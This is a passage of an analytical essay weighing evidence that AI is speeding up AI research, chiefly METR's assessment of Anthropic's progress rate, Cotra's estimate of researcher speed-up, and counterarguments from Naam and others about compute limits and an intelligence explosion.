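At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in nearly two. But the 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger than it was.

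METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so that adding the competitors' models distorts the comparison. METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Not everyone on the team agreed with this judgement, which also drew on evidence METR could not publish.

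According to Mowshowitz, an earlier Anthropic document estimated the speed-up at about 1.7 times, and adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. By that guess, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would be adding 0.72, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. If the pace rose only to 1.4, AI would be adding about 0.3.

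The interviews suggest how AI might have had this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". For now, AI contributes to AI research mainly by helping people work faster.

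Readers can't check most of this, so they have to largely trust METR for the figure of 80 per cent. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the evidence most relevant to λ and β.

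There are reasons to give METR's word some weight. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

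Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

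### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If effective compute grows twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast, because they have to supply all the extra growth. Cotra estimates that they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

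If training compute grows at a rate *g*<sub>C</sub> and methods had been improving at a rate *g*<sub>A</sub>, the factor is

2 + *g*<sub>C</sub>/*g*<sub>A</sub>.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, the factor is 3.3, slightly above Cotra's range. The 95 per cent range for the methods rate is about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the factor could be between 2.4 and 4.3. If overall progress sped up by only 1.4 times, the factor would be about 1.9. The calculation also assumes that the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, which would not hold if a new kind of training happened to suit the benchmarks.

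Cotra then works out how much more labour it takes to discover methods faster. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. A company with the same compute then needs four times the labour to double its rate of discovery, and nine times to triple it. Giving labour a different weight changes these multiples considerably.

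| Weight on labour | Labour needed to double discovery | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.67 | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

The assumption that experimental compute stayed on its old trend matters more. If Anthropic had twice as much as the trend implied, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 would fall to between 2 and 4.5. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used for experiments.

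The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about tenfold, and says substantially more or less is plausible.

This step is the most fragile. Suppose methods had been improving 3.5-fold a year and now improve two and a half times as fast, with λ equal to 1, λ/β at 0.95 and equal weights for labour and compute. Reaching the new pace takes about six times the labour. Sustaining it takes about 17 times the labour after three months and more than 300 times after a full year. A full year of AI-driven progress at that pace is therefore hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. Either research at Anthropic gets harder more slowly than the OpenAI estimate implies, or extra experimental compute and other factors account for much of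 the faster pace. If research does get harder more slowly, the loop is also closer to its threshold.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. A doubled pace does not show that the acceleration will compound, because progress speeds up while AI takes over more of the research, even if the ratio is below one. Once AI does all the work, progress keeps speeding up only if the ratio is above one.

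### Evidence from the researchers' own work

The labour speed-up that Cotra has in mind would be hard to achieve. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, explains that with a fourfold speed-up, Anthropic would have no preference between keeping its present AI tools and having no AI but employees who did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AIs were helping this much. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

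Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls in October, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The figure appears to support Cotra, though METR treated it as very loose evidence.

People often find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which participants estimated that AI had made them three times faster, at the median, but had increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. If thinking about speed leads Anthropic's staff to overstate value by the same proportion, the figure of 12 falls to roughly 6 to 8. METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

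The amount of code that engineers produce gives another estimate of the speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), in a personal analysis that others at METR dispute, applied several economic models to the increase in code. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if a line of code was worth as much as before.

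Experiments avoid the problem of self-reporting, but so far they are small. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AIs, so the gain over working without AI was presumably larger. It also covered only one task, with an easily measured result, and AI may help much less with choosing what to research.

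On this evidence, AI has likely made Anthropic's researchers at least twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up is possible, but that figure comes mostly from working backwards from METR's estimate of overall progress, so it cannot independently support that estimate.

### Reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected overall progress to increase by less, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People still decided what to work on and which results to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

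In the November report, however, agents working alone failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. This is consistent with the claim about an intern that can handle tasks of several days, since an intern gets directions and corrections. But the failures mean that researchers still have to check a lot of work, which limits how much time the agents save.

Decrypt reported in October, in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to most code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

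A month later, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Progress may have changed in that month, or he may have used the phrase to mean any help AI gives researchers. The October finding deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it came with measurements.

Google's experience shows that a company can use AI to write most of its code without improving its models noticeably faster. Its agents may have been less useful than Anthropic's, or something other than coding may have limited its research. Either way, the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up AI research.

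### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam doubts that even fully automated AI research would set off a runaway "intelligence explosion". In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If the loop's strength works like a reproduction number, it is now between 0.1 and 0.2. Naam argues that impressive figures for AI's work translate into much smaller gains in research. He also argues that maintaining progress already takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace.

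Moore's law is a good precedent for this last point, since the number of researchers had to rise eighteenfold to keep chip density growing at the same rate. If AI supplies the extra researchers that the next improvements need, companies can automate much of their research without progress speeding up. That would also fit Google's steady index.

In September, Naam listed the absence of runaway acceleration among his reasons. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is the strongest reply. On Naam's figures, a loop with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would eventually raise the pace of progress by only 11 to 25 per cent, whereas METR's central figures imply that AI has raised it by about 60 per cent (from 1.2 to 1.9). METR's lower estimate of 1.4 gives an increase of about 30 per cent, which is not far above Naam's range. Both calculations assume that the present pace has settled, and it may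 not have.

The ratio of 0.64 calculated from the OpenAI estimate is several times higher than Naam's but still below one, so a reader can reject Naam's numbers and still agree that AI research won't lead to runaway growth on a fixed supply of chips. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be next. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay, is agnostic about runaway growth. He doubts that it matters much in practice, because AI is already improving so fast that it may soon surpass people at most things without it.

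### Waiting for chips

A more specific objection is that researchers cannot make discoveries faster than their chips can test ideas. If an experiment takes a day to program and a day to run, an AI that programs it instantly doubles the pace of research, but no further improvement in programming can speed it up. Cotra's square-root formula has no such limit, because with compute fixed, a hundred times the labour always brings ten times the discoveries.

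Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by testing ideas on smaller models first, stopping unpromising runs early, or using AI to choose experiments more carefully. These savings are limited because the value of some improvements is apparent only at large scale. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This directly addresses the objection, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders don't know whether METR expected chips to be unimportant or expected Anthropic to have enough of them.

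The difference matters, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes clear. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute as well. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour and research compute both triple, progress triples, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain in logarithmic terms. If METR's 80 per cent is divided in the same proportion, AI's labour accounts for 44 per cent of the acceleration and the extra compute for 36 per cent.

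The split holds only if Anthropic found that much compute in a year when chips were scarce and customers wanted them too. If AI had multiplied labour by six but research compute had only doubled relative to its trend, labour would account for about 76 per cent of the combined gain, or 61 per cent of the whole acceleration. Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the public version of METR's assessment has no figures to confirm it.

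METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused the resulting progress, but that progress also required the purchase.

### How much is still bought

If AI progress came only from spending, it should not have sped up at Anthropic unless the inputs the company was buying also grew faster. Training compute did not grow faster, but progress probably did speed up, so the claim that progress comes only from spending looks wrong, at least for tasks with clear answers. It could still be right if research compute or hiring explains far more than METR thinks, or if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range.

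The weaker claim that AI research partly speeds itself up, but also depends on spending, holds up much better. Better algorithms let each chip do more research, and this part of the growth feeds itself. Adding chips takes money from investors or customers. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, which would come to nearly $6 million each over 250 working days. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that higher revenue also pays for more compute, so useful AI can strengthen both the research loop and the spending loop.

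AI has therefore begun to speed up Anthropic's progress, while the company's spending is still growing. The equation gives a rough estimate of how much AI's contribution matters. Suppose the supply of chips stopped growing, with λ equal to 1 and the same estimates that gave a ratio of 0.64. If a fixed number of people did the research, each doubling of *A* would take about twice as long as the previous one, and the fifth would take 18 times as long as the first. If AI did all the research, each doubling would take only 1.3 times as long as the previous one, and the fifth about three times as long as the first. Progress would slow in both cases, but with AI doing the research it could continue for years after spending levelled off.
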